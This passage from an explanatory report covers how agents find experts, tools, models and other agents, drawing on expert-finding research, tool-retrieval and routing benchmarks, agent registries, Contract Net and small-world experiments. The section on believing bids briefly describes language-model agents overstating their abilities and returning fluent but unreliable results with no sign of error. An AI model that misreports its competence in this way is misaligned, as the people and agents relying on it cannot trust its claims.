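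Managers who are copied into everyone's emails have the opposite problem, because their names appear beside topics they have never discussed. To give less weight to people who appear everywhere, Balog and colleagues tried multiplying a person's share of the names in a document by the natural logarithm of (all documents / documents that mention the person). In a collection of 10,000 documents, that factor is 0.7 for a manager who appears in 5,000 and 5.3 for a specialist who appears in 50. The weighting raised the plain profile model's average precision from 0.19 to 0.23 in 2005 and from 0.32 to 0.35 in 2006, but it made no significant difference to the document model and made the proximity version worse.

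Records also still list people who have left. Balog and de Rijke, in *Finding Experts and their Details in E-mail Corpora*, took possible experts from message headers and their contact details from signatures. That gives the agent an address to write to, but one from an old signature may no longer work. The person who wrote to CSIRO about selenium asked for a current e-mail address. An agent can check names against today's staff list and give recent documents more weight. It shouldn't discard a leaver's documents altogether, since others who worked on them may still be there.

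The hardest people to find are those who know a great deal but write little, because better weighting can't help when there are no documents to weigh. In the earlier example, the document model found Ruth only because she had proposed the meeting by e-mail. If she had walked over to Tomas's desk instead, the account manager would have been the only candidate under either model. Even when the method works, it finds someone who deals with discounts, and that person may not know the limit for this customer.

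Some expertise shows up more in what people do than in what they write. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, had language models infer experts' unspoken know-how from their behaviour and put it into words. These explanations improved other people's decisions more than the experts' own explanations did. This suggests that an agent should look at who approved past discounts as well as who wrote about them, and that asking the expert won't be enough for some kinds of know-how.

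### Busy experts and private messages

The person who knows most may be asleep, on leave or tired of being asked. Aardvark therefore favoured people who were online, were usually active at that time of day and had not received a question recently. It usually contacted each person less than once a day, and users could set their own limits.

Even so, about 20 per cent of its users gave 85 per cent of the answers. Some people enjoy answering, but a system that learns from past answers can add to the imbalance, because each good answer makes the person who gave it look like a better choice next time. A company's software agents could make this worse if they all consult the same ranking and write to the person at the top.

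One remedy is to count the delay from the queue as part of the time it takes to ask. Suppose Ruth has a 0.9 chance of knowing an answer, her deputy has a 0.5 chance, and asking either takes 3 minutes. Ruth has the higher chance per minute, 0.3 compared with 0.17. But if she already has so many questions waiting that another would take 9 minutes of the company's time instead of 3, her chance per minute falls to 0.1, and the agent should try the deputy first.

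Mining messages also raises a privacy problem, which the TREC researchers avoided by using public web pages. An agent inside a company may be able to search private messages, and even a list of names can reveal what is in them. If a search for "redundancies" ranks first a department head who has never mentioned the subject openly, the person searching could infer that the head has discussed it in private. The company can prevent this by limiting each search to messages that the person using the agent is allowed to read. The search will then miss some knowledgeable people, since colleagues may discuss a subject such as a discount limit only in private.

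Aardvark gave the people it indexed more control. They decided which of their accounts to connect, could ask why Aardvark had picked them for a question, and could change their topics if they disagreed. They could also decline a question without the asker learning that they had received it.

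## How can an agent choose among thousands of tools, models and other agents?

Software that looks for human experts has to infer what people know from their e-mails and documents, which they mostly wrote for colleagues to read. Tools and software agents usually come with a description written to help others find them. This should make the search easier, but many descriptions are vague or out of date, and an agent may have to choose among tens of thousands of tools and other agents.

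### Too many descriptions to read

A language model can use a tool only if its input includes a description of what the tool does and which values it needs. With ten tools, the harness can include all ten descriptions. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 43,215 tools from more than 30 public datasets, with descriptions averaging 175 tokens, in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*. Including every description would give the model about 7.5 million tokens to process before doing any work, roughly the length of 50 novels. Training a model to memorise the tools is no better, because tools change often and retraining is expensive.

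Many agents now reach their tools through servers, which are programs that offer tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 10,000 MCP servers exist, but most require a key or an account with another service. The benchmark started from 5,588 listings in one marketplace and kept 70 servers, with 527 tools in total, after removing those with such requirements and checking that the rest worked. An agent that finds the right tool may therefore still need permission to use it.

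### How tool retrieval works

The usual solution is to search the descriptions and load only the most relevant ones:

1. In advance, an *embedding model* turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. When a request arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the software fetches the descriptions whose vectors are nearest.
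3. A *reranker*, a slower model that reads the request and a description together, puts the fetched descriptions in a better order.
4. The harness adds the top few to the agent's input, and the agent chooses among them.

If all vectors have a length of 1, the software can measure how close two of them are by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose the renewal agent needs to know what a customer paid last year, and its request becomes the vector (0.6, 0.8). A tool that searches invoices has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A currency converter has the vector (1, 0) and scores 0.6. The invoice tool ranks first even if its description never uses the word "paid". Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

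Researchers often score such rankings by *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which gives more credit for correct results nearer the top. A correct result in position i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, so first place earns 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. NDCG is the total divided by the highest total any order could earn. If a task needs two tools and the search puts them first and third, it earns 1.5 of a possible 1.63 points, for an NDCG of 0.92, or 92 on a scale of 100. NDCG at 10 counts only the first ten results.

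Shi and colleagues used their collection to build ToolRet, a test with 7,615 requests. The table shows average NDCG at 10, first for the request alone and then with an added hint, such as a sentence saying that the tool should turn speech into text.

| Method | Request alone | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 22.3 | 36.5 |
| Embedding model (NV-Embed-v1) | 33.8 | 42.7 |
| The same, plus the best reranker | 35.5 | 47.5 |

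With the request alone, even the best combination ranked all the tools a task needed in the top ten only 34 per cent of the time. Some rerankers made the order worse. One reason for the low scores is that people describe what they want to achieve, while tool descriptions cover what a tool does, so the two share few words. On a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1, requests and correct tools scored 0.06, compared with 0.27 for queries and documents in a standard collection of search tests.

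The hints helped a lot, but GPT-4o wrote them to match what the correct tools do, so they partly revealed the answer. An agent could write its own hint, but it would have to guess what sort of tool exists. But ToolRet probably understates how well the search works, because it merges many datasets, and a tool from one counts as wrong for a request from another even if it could fulfill that request.

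Poor retrieval also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On one set of tasks, GPT-3.5 passed 62 per cent with hand-picked tools and 50.6 per cent with tools that an embedding model had found. Shi and colleagues then trained several search models to score the correct tools above ten similar but wrong ones in each of more than 200,000 examples. Agents using the retrained models passed 10 to 20 per cent more tasks. These models are now old, and the test allowed only one search per task, whereas an agent that gets poor results can search again in different words.

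### Choosing from a shortlist

In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested the last step, in which the agent chooses among tools it can already see. They wrote 1,000 tasks for 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Each task gives the agent between 6 and 37 tools, about 15 on average. The agent needs about four of them, and the rest are plausible distractors. The request never names a tool, and nearly every task requires tools from at least two servers.

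Muse Spark did best of the 20 models in the May 2026 results, passing 82.2 per cent of tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 78.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 40.2. An automated diagnosis assigned each failure one main cause. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 9 per cent of failures across all the models, but only 1.7 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, or about four of its 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 more often failed by combining the tools' results incorrectly. Some older models failed without calling any tools, as o3 Pro did in 40 per cent of its failures.

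By the spring of 2026, strong models could choose well from a shortlist. In MCP-Atlas, that shortlist always includes the correct tools, but an agent with a catalogue of 40,000 tools depends on a search to produce it. If the search misses a tool, even a better model can't choose it, though it may detect that something is missing and search again.

### From yellow pages to agent cards

Directories of software agents are older than language models. In the 1990s, designers of multi-agent systems had agents advertise their services to a *matchmaker*, a program that compared each request with the advertisements and returned the names of suitable agents. A *broker* also passed on the request and brought back the answer. FIPA, a standards body for agents, later specified a "directory facilitator", where agents registered what they could do and others searched the entries. The facilitator could not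 guarantee that the entries were accurate.

These systems relied on formal vocabularies that every agent had to share. Today's equivalent of an advertisement is the *agent card*, a file in a standard format that describes what an agent does, where to reach it and how to get access. Agent cards are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to communicate with each other. They mix structured fields with ordinary prose, which a language model can read without a shared vocabulary.

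A *registry* collects such descriptions and makes them searchable. In *AgentHub*, Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) review several registries, including the MCP Registry, which lists MCP servers and their tools, and the Agent Name Service, which finds agents by name much as the internet's domain name system finds websites. They argue that existing registries give too little information about whether an agent works as described or is still maintained. Their prototype, also called AgentHub, attaches evidence such as test results to a particular version of an agent, since a later version may behave differently. It also records whether each version is active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and does not offer retired or revoked versions to anyone searching.

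Whoever writes an agent's description can word it to attract requests that the agent handles badly.

Pautsch and colleagues tried interviewing agents instead of relying only on their descriptions. The first stage of their search looks through the agent cards using keywords, embeddings or both. The second stage puts questions to the leading candidates and has a language model judge from their replies whether they suit the request. The researchers tested this on eight agents, arranged in four pairs with overlapping abilities, and 24 requests, each with one intended agent.

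| Method | Right agent first | Right agent in top three | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 75.0% | 91.7% | 0.01 s |
| Embeddings | 66.7% | 100% | 0.85 s |
| Both | 83.3% | 95.8% | 0.57 s |
| Both, then interviews | 73.6% | 98.6% | 101.3 s |

The interviews made the search almost 180 times slower, and the right agent came first less often. That drop amounts to only two or three of the 24 requests, so it may not mean much. The researchers had also decided in advance which agent was right for each request, based on what they had designed each agent to do. Choosing another agent counted as a mistake even if an interview had correctly shown that it could do the job just as well. Pautsch and colleagues now present the interviews more as a way to gather evidence about an agent than as a way to improve the ranking. A registry could store and reuse that evidence, so that each seeker would not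 have to wait 100 seconds.

### Testing nearly 10,000 agents

Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSearchBench*, judged agents by running them. They collected 9,759 agents from public platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Google Cloud Marketplace, and could run 7,867 of them. They then used GPT-5.2 to write two kinds of task:

- 2,952 concrete queries, such as a request to turn a particular *Nature* article into a mind map for a graduate student. Of these, 500 combine several jobs that may need different agents.
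- 259 vague descriptions, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources." Each comes with about ten concrete queries that put it into practice.

The researchers used a blend of three search methods to pick 20 candidate agents for each query and made 66,740 runs, because running every agent on every query would have taken more than 20 million. A language model scored each result from 1 to 5, and an agent counted as suitable for a query if it scored at least 4. When three people checked 500 runs, they agreed with the model about suitability almost 97 per cent of the time. An agent's relevance to a vague description depends on how many of the associated queries it can handle.

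The paper's best scores are 37.5 for concrete queries and 23.1 for vague descriptions. It labels these as NDCG at rank 5, but they are probably for rank 1. NDCG equals precision in every row of that column, as it does when only the first result counts, and the recall figures make sense only if the column is for rank 1. If so, the best method ranked a suitable agent first for 37.5 per cent of the concrete queries. The table below relabels the columns accordingly, so its "top 5" scores are those the paper gives for the top 10.

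| Search method | Concrete, first result | Concrete, top 5 | Vague, first result | Vague, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 32.4 | 26.7 | 16.4 | 13.4 |
| Qwen-Embedding 8B | 25.3 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| BGE-Large v1.5 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 23.1 | 19.3 |
| Tool-Embed | 34.0 | 28.4 | 21.2 | 20.1 |
| ToolRet | 37.5 | 31.7 | 21.2 | 19.9 |

ToolRet here is a search model from Shi and colleagues, and Tool-Embed is another model trained to find tools. Surprisingly, on the concrete queries, plain keyword search gave a correct first result slightly more often than any general-purpose embedding model tested, including one with eight billion parameters.

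This result probably overstates how well keyword search works, however. GPT-5.2 wrote the queries from the agents' own documentation, so the two are likely to share words. The researchers also chose which agents to run by blending BM25, BGE and ToolRet. They didn't run agents that these three missed, so a good agent found only by another method presumably counted as unsuitable. When Wu and colleagues tried small sets of questions from existing tests, the first result from keyword search was right for only 4 per cent of general academic questions and 6 per cent of financial ones, compared with 25 and 24 per cent for ToolRet.

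Vague descriptions were hard for every method. The researchers also checked whether each list of results included at least one suitable agent for every query behind a description. Even the top 20 results met this test for at most 3.4 per cent of descriptions. A person who wants help with "news and web sources" may need several agents, and the request doesn't make clear which ones.

### Examples and trial runs

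The low scores partly reflect a gap between agents' descriptions and their actual performance. Two agents with nearly identical descriptions can perform very differently, and an agent sometimes succeeds at something its documentation never mentions. The researchers gave such successes only partial credit when ranking agents because they may be less reliable. In a separate test, search methods ranked 20 good candidates. On concrete queries, a random order scored 51 for NDCG at 5, and the best reranker, using GPT-5.2, scored 64.6.

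One easy way to narrow the gap is to add examples of an agent's use to the text that the software searches. Wu and colleagues report that this helped most methods, perhaps because developers often take their examples from things the agent has done successfully. With examples, BGE's first result was right for about 37 per cent of concrete queries, up from 32, but ToolRet's score fell by about the same amount.

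A more direct approach is to give the candidates a trial. For each vague description, a language model wrote a test question, the candidate agents answered it, and a language model scored their answers. Rerankers could then take the scores into account. On 100 descriptions, the trials changed NDCG at 5 as follows:

| Reranker | Without trial | With trial | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.9 | 58.2 | +0.4% |
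| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.8 | 61.7 | +1.5% |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 61.0 | 61.9 | +1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 59.6 | −2.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that trials can improve rankings substantially, but the gains were small, and GPT-5.2 did better without the trial. A single question may be too small a sample of what a vague description covers. The trials helped most when the agents' answers differed in quality, since otherwise the results can't change the seeker's choice.

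### Routing between language models

Aardvark routed questions to people, and similar systems route them to language models, choosing a model before any model starts to answer. One simple router groups past questions by their embeddings and records how often each model answered the questions in each group correctly. When a new question arrives, the router finds the nearest group and uses the model with the best record there.

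*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using the answers of 33 models to questions from 21 datasets. Twenty of the models were small, with around 7 billion parameters, and 13 were leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Different models were best at mathematics, code and logic, so choosing a model for each question could give better results than using the same model for all of them.

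Among the small models, the leading routers performed almost equally well, and one of them used just the grouping method above. These top routers did about as well as a rule that picks the best model for each dataset, so they may have learned little more than to tell mathematics questions from coding questions. Replacing the embedding model with a much weaker one made no significant difference.

The routers did badly on questions that only a few models could answer. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right, two of the best routers chose a correct model 24.6 and 23.2 per cent of the time, compared with at most 15 per cent for random choice. An agent looking for rare knowledge is in much the same position, since nearly everyone it could ask will be unable to help.

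With the leading models, the best router was about 4 per cent more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or could match its accuracy for 31.7 per cent less money. Several other routers did no better than sending everything to GPT-5. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7 per cent less accurate, but the comparison isn't exact because it chose from its own set of models. Li and colleagues also found that adding more models soon brought little benefit, and that a small, well-chosen set could beat a larger random one.

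### Paying less for more mistakes

New models appear constantly, and many routers need retraining to include them. *SCOPE-Router* (Yu, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) avoids this by giving every model the same 1,024 test tasks and turning the results into a profile of what it gets right and at what price. The router learns to match queries with profiles, so a new model can be added once it has completed the test tasks.

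Half the test tasks are sampled at random, and a fifth are chosen for variety. The remaining 30 per cent are chosen to favour tasks that some models complete and others fail, and tasks on which the successful models differ widely in price. Disagreement between models is measured as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that succeed at the task. It is 1 when half of them succeed and 0 when all or none do.

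During training, the router learns a target for each pair of query and model. The target is zero if the model gets the answer wrong. If the answer is right, the target is

R = exp(−k · (C − C_min))

where C is what the model's answer cost, C_min is the cost of the cheapest correct answer, and k sets how much price matters. The cheapest correct model gets a target of 1, and dearer ones get less.

Yu and colleagues tested the router on coding, questions about images and web research, with 11 models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

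| Choice of model | Accuracy | Cost per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cheapest | 67.7% | $19 |
| SCOPE-Router | 81.7% | $46 |
| Always the strongest | 86.9% | $308 |
| Perfect routing | 95.3% | $60 |

The router costs 85 per cent less than always using the strongest model, but it gets 521 more tasks wrong in every 10,000, so it saves about 50 cents per extra mistake. That is worthwhile if someone can find and fix a mistake for less, but a wrong discount in a renewal quote would cost the company far more. The last row shows that a router that always chose the cheapest model able to get the answer right would be more accurate than the strongest model, at about a fifth of the price.

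Another option is to ask several models at once. Wei, Yang and colleagues (September 2026), in *FlexRouter*, point out that the highest-scoring models often make the same mistakes . Their router therefore balances quality against similarity. For two models with quality scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the value of the pair is

q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²)

Two models that each score 0.9 but have a similarity of 0.95 have a combined value of 0.06. Replacing one with a model that scores only 0.7, but has a similarity of 0.3 to the other, raises the value to 0.36. When the router could choose up to ten of 3,811 models, at least one of its choices was right on 86.3 per cent of questions, averaged over five tests. A method that scored each model separately reached 83.3 per cent. Wei and colleagues leave it to other methods to pick the correct answer from those the chosen models give.

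### A thousand simulated experts

Routers mostly choose between models that differ in ability, whereas a seeker often has to choose between holders that have different information. In 2025, TREC, the conference that ran the expert-finding tests described earlier, created a task closer to the seeker's problem. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers simulated 1,131 expert models. All of them used the same language model, but each could search only its own collection of web pages. One might have pages about cinema and another pages about finance.

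The participating research groups had to rank all 1,131 experts for new questions. They had the experts' answers to about 15,000 questions and the probabilities that the model had assigned to the words in each answer, but no descriptions of the experts.

The best of the 19 entries scored 17.4 out of 100 on NDCG at 10, which is weak, but the test was also small. The organisers started with 50 questions and obtained reference answers for 37. Only 16 of those received even a partly correct answer from any expert, so each question accounts for about 6 per cent of the average. The small gaps between the leading entries therefore mean little. GPT-5 judged the answers because a plan to use human judges fell through.

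One group reused methods for finding human experts, treating each simulated expert as a person and its past answers as documents. Searching the answers individually worked better than merging each expert's answers into one profile, just as the document model usually beat the plain profile model in earlier TREC tests. The group also removed answers that amounted to "No result found", because they contain the question's words but show that the expert lacked the knowledge. Another group used the model's confidence in its own answers as a sign of quality.

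Learning about experts this way takes many questions. With 1,131 experts and about 15,000 questions, the organisers had to produce nearly 17 million responses, many of them standard replies for experts with nothing relevant. The method suits programs better than people such as Ruth and Tomas, who would soon stop replying to thousands of test questions.

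## How can an agent find a holder when there is no directory?

An agent with no directory to search and no useful records to mine can *broadcast* its question to everyone and wait for a holder to come forward. It can instead ask one person who might know and follow that person's referrals. Following referrals interrupts fewer people than broadcasting, but it takes longer and works only if people know something about their colleagues.

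### Announce, bid, award, report

The classic design for broadcasting among programs is the Contract Net protocol. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, devised it for networks of computers, or "nodes", that share out work without a central controller. One example is a network that tracks vehicles, in which some nodes have sensors and others have the power to process what the sensors pick up. They find each other in four steps:

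1. *Announce*: A node with a task, the "manager", sends out a short description of it, the conditions a bidder must meet, the details a bid should include, and a deadline. In the example, node 25 wants bids only from nodes in its own area that have sensors.
2. *Bid*: Each node checks whether it is eligible and compares the task with others on offer. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of its three sensors.
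3. *Award*: The manager chooses one or more bidders, and need not wait for the deadline if a bid is good enough. Node 25 asks node 42 for data from two of its sensors.
4. *Report*: The winner, now the "contractor", does the work and sends back the result.

Smith points out that the task can be to supply information. The seeker then learns from a bid that the bidder has the information and is willing to send it. If the renewal agent announced that it needed a customer's discount limit, Ruth and Tomas would both bid, and the agent would pick one of them. Since the limit is a single number, they might as well send it instead of bidding. Separate bids are more useful when answering takes much longer than saying that you can.

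Silence is harder to interpret, because it may mean that no node can do the task, or that those that could are busy or prefer other tasks. Smith therefore lets the manager demand an immediate response, in which a node can say that it is busy, is ineligible, or ranked the task low. Such responses would help an agent judge whether anyone has the fact it needs. If all eight colleagues reply that they don't know the limit, for example, the agent can stop looking.

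If the manager has to write to each of n nodes separately and b of them bid, the exchange takes n + b + 2 messages. With two bids, that is 12 messages for eight colleagues and 404 for 400. If each of 400 agents announces one question to all the others, they send 159,600 announcements, so the traffic grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. A shared channel lets an agent reach all the others with one message, but they all still have to read it.

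Smith warns that announcements can saturate a busy network and suggests several remedies. Managers can set stricter conditions for bidding, announce tasks to only some nodes, or award tasks directly without an announcement. Idle nodes can also advertise that they are free. But a manager can choose which nodes to contact only if it already has some idea which ones are suitable, which amounts to having a small directory.

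### Can the agent believe the bids?

Contract Net has no step for checking a bid. That was reasonable in Smith's network, where the nodes cooperated and a program could easily check whether it had a sensor. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) lists the lack of a way to verify capabilities among Contract Net's limitations today.

Language models may bid inaccurately even when they have no reason to mislead anyone. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) observes that they judge their own competence poorly, and that an open network also gives every provider an incentive to overstate its abilities. Its hypothetical example is an agent that advertises contract review and returns a clean, fluent summary, although its model can't reliably track which party indemnifies which. The agent that hired it gets no sign that anything is wrong.

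*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a program that runs Contract Net with language-model agents. It scores each bid as the bidder's stated confidence minus 0.1 for every second the bidder expects to take. A bidder that is 90 per cent confident and needs eight seconds scores 0.1, while one that is 30 per cent confident and needs one second scores 0.2 and wins. Even without the time penalty, the program would favour the agents that most overestimate themselves.

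Mistaken bids also become a bigger problem as the audience grows. Suppose the two holders always bid, and everyone else has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing they know the answer. The agent can expect 0.6 mistaken bids among eight colleagues and about 40 in a company of 400, alongside the two good bids in each case.

Broadcasting a request should work better when the agents receiving it can check what they have. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025), Salemi, Parmar and colleagues divided a large collection of data files among helper agents, which studied their files in advance. When the main agent needed data, it posted a request on a shared "blackboard" without needing to know which helper had the data. Each helper decided whether to respond and couldn't see the others' responses.

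On three sets of data-science tasks, using models of the time such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, this arrangement raised the success rate by 13 to 57 per cent relative to the best rival method. The rivals included a method in which a central agent assigned work to the helpers. The system's combined precision and recall score for finding the right files rose by at most 9 per cent, so better finding may explain only part of the improvement. All the helpers belonged to one system and had nothing to gain from a false claim.

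### Reaching a stranger through acquaintances

Much of the evidence about finding people through other people comes from experiments with chains of messages. In *An Experimental Study of the Small World Problem*, Travers and Milgram recruited 296 volunteers in Nebraska and Boston in the 1960s and asked them to get a folder to a stockbroker living in Sharon, Massachusetts. Volunteers who didn't know him personally had to post it to someone they knew on first-name terms, who received the same instructions. Of the 217 folders the volunteers sent on, 64 reached him, through an average of 5.2 intermediaries.

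Folders that reached the stockbroker through his business contacts needed 4.6 intermediaries on average, compared with 6.1 for those that went through his home town. Travers and Milgram explain that folders got to the town easily but then circulated there, because senders had no information that would help them choose whom to try next. Someone in the brokerage business could direct a folder to his firm, and someone at the firm could direct it to him.

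Dodds, Muhamad and Watts (2003), in *An experimental study of search in global social networks*, repeated the experiment by e-mail, with more than 60,000 participants and 18 targets in 13 countries. They assigned targets 98,847 times, but participants started only roughly 24,000 chains. Of these, 384 reached their target, which is about 1.6 per cent of the chains started and 0.4 per cent of the assignments.

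Completed chains averaged about four steps, so the low completion rate doesn't mean the targets were far away. Recipients passed the message on only about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent in the earlier experiment. At the lower rate, 0.3 per cent of chains would survive six steps, compared with 18 per cent at the higher rate.

This also makes the completed chains misleadingly short. If 37 per cent of people pass the message on, a seven-step chain is about 20 times less likely to be completed than a four-step one, so each completed seven-step chain should count for about 20 four-step ones. After correcting for this, Dodds and colleagues estimated a median of five to seven steps.

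*Social Search in “Small-World” Experiments* (Goel, Muhamad and Watts, 2009) analyses 162,328 chains from this experiment and a later one, allowing for differences in how well people choose someone who will pass a message on. It estimates that about half of all chains would finish within six or seven steps if nobody dropped out, but that some very long chains would make the mean much longer. Two people can be linked by a short chain of acquaintances that neither can find.

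Some targets were much easier to reach than others. Of the 384 completed chains, 168 reached a professor in Ithaca, New York, while none reached a student in Split or an unemployed man in Bandung. Most of the participants had been to university, so they may have started out socially much closer to the professor.

Dodds and colleagues also asked people why they had chosen the next person. In successful chains, 37 per cent of the reasons were that the next person's profession was similar to the target's, compared with 8 per cent in failed chains. Only 1.6 per cent were that the person had many friends, compared with 8.2 per cent in failed chains. An agent should probably prefer someone in a related job over someone with many contacts.

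In chains like these, one refusal ends the search, because only the person holding the message can pass it on. With referrals, names come back to the seeker, which can try somebody else if one person doesn't reply. If each person has a 37 per cent chance of replying, a forwarded message gets through five steps less than 1 per cent of the time. An agent that gets three equally useful names at every step has a 75 per cent chance of hearing from at least one of them at each step, and a 24 per cent chance of getting through all five. Colleagues probably reply more often than strangers, which would raise the success rate further.

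### When local search is fast

In these experiments, people could see only their own acquaintances. In 2000, Jon Kleinberg worked out when that is enough to find a short path. Adamic and Adar's *How to search a social network* summarises his result. In his model, people are spread evenly over a map, and each passes a message to whichever acquaintance lives closest to the target. If the chance that two people know each other is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, the expected number of steps grows no faster than (ln N)², where N is the number of people. Going from a thousand people to a million only quadruples that limit.

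The square matters because it gives you about as many acquaintances in each distance range. Four times as many people live 2 to 4 kilometres away as live 1 to 2 kilometres away, but you are only a quarter as likely to know each of them. The same is true of every further doubling. Whoever has the message, at any distance from the target, therefore has roughly a 1 in ln N chance of knowing someone at most half as far away from it. Reaching the target takes about ln N halvings, and each halving takes about ln N steps, so the total is about (ln N)² steps.

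Kleinberg proved that in a large network of this kind, local search is much slower whenever the chance of knowing someone falls off either faster or more slowly than the square of the distance. If it falls off faster, acquaintances mostly live nearby, so the message travels only a short distance at each step. If acquaintances are just as likely to live far away as nearby, the message can make long jumps but can't home in on the target, because people near him are no more likely to know him than people far away.

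Distance can also mean distance within an organisation. When groups sit inside larger groups, like teams inside departments, local search is fast if the chance that two people know each other is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group they both belong to.

### Searching a company's e-mail network

Adamic and Adar tested these ideas on about three months of e-mail at HP Labs. They counted two people as contacts if each had sent the other at least six e-mails, ignoring messages to more than ten people. The resulting network had 430 people, with a median of ten contacts each. They then simulated sending messages between random pairs of people, using three rules for choosing the next person.

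| Pass the message to the contact who | Median steps | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| has the most contacts | 16 | 43.2 |
| is closest to the target in the organisation chart | 4 | 5.0 |
| sits closest to the target | 6 | 11.7 |

The shortest possible paths averaged 3.1 steps, so searching with the organisation chart worked almost as well as seeing the whole network. The mean for these searches was higher than the median because four people had only one contact each and were hard to find. When those four were excluded as targets, the mean fell to 4.5 steps. Seeking out the best-connected people worked badly because few people at HP Labs had very many contacts, and people with few contacts were hard to find this way.

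The pattern of contacts was close to Kleinberg's ideal. The chance that two people were in contact was proportional to g^(−3/4), where g is the size of the smallest unit they shared, while the ideal is g^(−1). People therefore had slightly too many distant contacts, and too few close ones, for searching to work best.

Local search was much less effective among more than 2,000 Stanford students who had listed their friends on a website. Even after Adamic and Adar removed students with fewer than three friends listed, their best rule took a median of 20 steps. Students in different dormitories had a 0.3 per cent chance of being listed as friends, however far apart the dormitories were, so getting geographically closer to the target didn't help. Many friendships and nearly all casual acquaintances were also missing from the data.

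In all these experiments, the sender knew who the target was. The renewal agent, by contrast, can write to anyone in the company but doesn't know whom to write to. It can apply the same idea to subjects, by asking whoever works closest to discounts and then someone closer still. But the account manager works close to discounts, yet doesn't know the limit. The HP Labs results show that an organisation chart is a good guide to who talks to whom, which is only indirect evidence of who knows what.

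### Software that learns who refers well

ReferralWeb, which Henry Kautz, Bart Selman and Mehul Shah described in 1997, guessed who knew whom from names that appeared close together on web pages. *Searching Social Networks* (Yu and Singh, 2003) reports that an early version used e-mail logs, but later ones left e-mail out because users worried about their privacy. ReferralWeb treated the network as fixed and searched it for paths to an expert, without learning from the results.

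Yu and Singh wanted software that would learn. In their design, every person has an agent that answers questions, offers referrals or does neither. Each agent keeps two kinds of rating for the others: *expertise*, which covers what they know, and *sociability*, which measures how good their referrals are. It decides whom to ask using a weighted average of the two:

relevance = (1 − w) · expertise on this question + w · sociability

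Suppose w, the weight on sociability, is 0.3. The account manager scores 0.3 for expertise on discounts and 0.2 for sociability, which gives 0.27. The office manager scores 0.1 and 0.9, which gives 0.34, so the agent asks her first even though she knows less about discounts. Ranking people by p/c, their own chance of knowing per minute, would put the account manager ahead of her.

When an answer arrives, the seeker's agent updates its ratings of the answerer and everyone whose referrals led to the answerer. The person who made the last referral gets the most credit or blame, and the amount halves with each step back along the chain. Ratings rise slowly and fall quickly. If a referral leads to no answer, nobody loses credit.

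The agent also has to choose which referral to follow first. It multiplies the strengths of the referrals along each chain, and adds the results if several chains lead to the same person. If it rates the office manager at 0.8 and she recommends Tomas with a strength of 0.5, he gets 0.4. If the analyst, whom it rates at 0.5, also recommends him with a strength of 0.4, he gets another 0.2, for a total of 0.6.

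Yu and Singh tested referrals on a simulated network of 4,933 AI researchers, whom they linked by co-authorship and an equal number of random connections. Of these, 287 counted as experts based on their publications. When agents could ask only their immediate neighbours, they had a 14 per cent chance of finding an expert in a field their user had published in. Referrals raised this to 57 per cent. For other fields, the chance rose from 0.6 to 19 per cent. Extending referral chains beyond five or six steps barely helped, since the remaining experts had no social connection to the seeker. The agents found significantly more experts after each had sent ten questions and learned from the results.

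These simulated agents always recognised an expert when they found one, which real seekers can't always do. Yu and Singh also built a working prototype, MARS, but only a small group at their university tried it. New users registered their fields of expertise on a server, so MARS still relied on a central directory to get people started.

### An agent in 864 simulated companies

Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested a language-model agent that follows referrals. The agent had to document a data table by talking to simulated employees. It started with the table's name and columns, but not what they meant. Both the agent and the employees ran on GPT-4o mini, an old, small model.

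Before each run, the researchers spread knowledge of the table through the company like a disease. One employee, "patient zero", knew everything about it. Each column was a separate fact that employees could pass on to their contacts, who included both their teammates and some informal connections elsewhere. The rate at which they did so fell over time t:

β(t) = β₀ · e^(−γt)

For example, if β₀ and γ are both 0.5, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.18 after two periods and 0.07 after four. Facts therefore tend to stop spreading before everybody has them, so different people in the company hold different pieces of the table.

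The agent knew the formal hierarchy but not the informal connections. It worked as follows:

1. It kept a stack of people to ask, starting with junior staff to avoid burdening their managers.
2. It greeted the person at the top, asked a question and rewrote its description of the table using the reply.
3. It scored the description out of 10 and noted what was missing.
4. It decided whether to ask the same person another question or move on.
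5. If someone named a colleague who was likely to know more, it moved that colleague to the top of the stack.

The agent stopped once it considered the description good enough. The researchers ran 864 simulations, three for each of 288 combinations of settings such as company size and the number of informal connections.

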